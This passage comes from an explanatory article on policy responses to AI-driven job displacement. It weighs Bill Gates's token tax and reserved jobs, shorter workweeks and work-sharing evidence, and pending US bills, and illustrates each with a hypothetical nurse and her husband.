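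A tax on tokens is also hard to limit to particular uses. Gates wants to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper, but a nurse may write up her notes with the same AI model that an insurance company uses to replace her husband. Companies could claim that their use is helpful, and tax inspectors would have trouble proving otherwise.

Gates also wants to reserve some work for people because he doesn't think retraining will be enough, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). If the government reserved customer service, the husband would keep his $45,000 and the insurer's customers would pay for it. Gates also suggests holding AI back in some jobs for years or decades, so that a 55-year-old builder doesn't have to retrain as a carer. According to GeekWire, he has been discussing with Claude how to raise the human share of work to 40% and spread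 that work among more people through shorter workdays and earlier retirement. He says he doesn't know who should choose the jobs or how to stop companies from cheating.

Gates's three main proposals are new institutions, reserved jobs and the AI tax. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni shares Gates's worries about young workers and the shrinking tax base. But in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) argues that two of the three proposals would fail.

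### Shorter workweeks

Sharing the work would help this family more than any of the payments. If the insurance company needed a fifth less labor and put everybody on a four-day week, the husband would keep his job and earn $36,000. More than half the states also have work-sharing programs, which pay part of an unemployment benefit to people whose employer has cut their hours. If the benefit replaced half of his lost pay, he would get another $4,500 a year for as long as it lasted. This works only if some human work remains and his employer agrees.

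A law could instead shorten the work week for everyone and keep weekly pay the same, so that families take higher productivity as free time. To go from five days to four without losing pay, the nurse and her husband would both need to earn 25% more per hour, which would take about 11 years if pay grows 2.1% a year. For the nurse alone to replace his income, her pay would have to rise 60%, which would take 23 years at the same rate. With a four-day week, the couple would gain two free days a week between them instead of the five they would gain if he quit, but they would keep both careers and the insurance of a second paycheck.

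Governments have often cut hours in the hope of creating jobs, with poor results. France shortened its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than people who were already working less. France cut the week to 35 hours around 2000, starting with larger companies. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared larger companies with smaller ones and found no clear gain in employment, though more people changed employers or took second jobs.

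One reason is that cutting weekly hours without cutting pay makes each hour of work more expensive. Going from 39 hours to 35 raises the hourly cost by 11%, and going from five days to four raises it by 25%. If the insurance company were already considering replacing the husband with AI, the higher cost would give it another reason to do so.

Voluntary trials look much better. In Iceland, about 2,500 workers, most of them in public services, cut their week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 between 2015 and 2019 with no loss of pay, and researchers reported that productivity stayed the same or improved. In Britain, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees tried a shorter week for six months in 2022, and 56 decided to continue it. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 141 organizations in six countries that cut hours without cutting pay, and found less burnout and higher job satisfaction than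 at 12 companies that made no change.

However, the companies in the British trial volunteered, presumably because they expected it to work. Many did office work, so they could drop meetings and waste less time. A nurse can't fit five days of patients into four, so her hospital would need to hire more nurses. The trials also provide little evidence about layoffs, since few of these employers were choosing between shorter hours and replacing people with AI.

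### Bills and laws

Congress has enacted only one of these ideas, the children's investment accounts, and only in limited form. It did so after Amodei's first warning but before the other statements Fortune compared in November. Bezos's tax cut was still "a pitch, not legislation" in late May, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jeff Bezos Wants to Eliminate Income Taxes for Half of America* (2026). There is no federal basic income or tax on AI tokens. Congress let the wage insurance program for trade-displaced workers lapse for new applicants in 2022, and the husband wouldn't have qualified anyway, because he lost his job to software.

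Efforts to collect better data on layoffs have made a little more progress. In 2025, New York State began asking employers to say on layoff notices whether automation was a reason. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department.

In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to shorten the standard workweek by requiring overtime pay after 32 hours instead of 40 and forbidding employers to cut weekly pay. It never came to a vote. Spain's parliament voted down a 37.5-hour week in September 2025.

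Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wrote *The Two-Income Trap*, had a wealth-tax bill before Congress when Bezos spoke in May, according to CBS News (2026). A wealth tax could pay for some of the income support, but the bill alone would not send any money to a family that has lost a paycheck.

Anthropic has committed $200 million of its own, though Fortune found few details about how it would spend the money. Divided among 10 million displaced workers, that would be $20 each, so it might pay for research or training but not for the workers' rent. If the husband lost his job this month, he could collect unemployment insurance, which in most states would run out by the summer.
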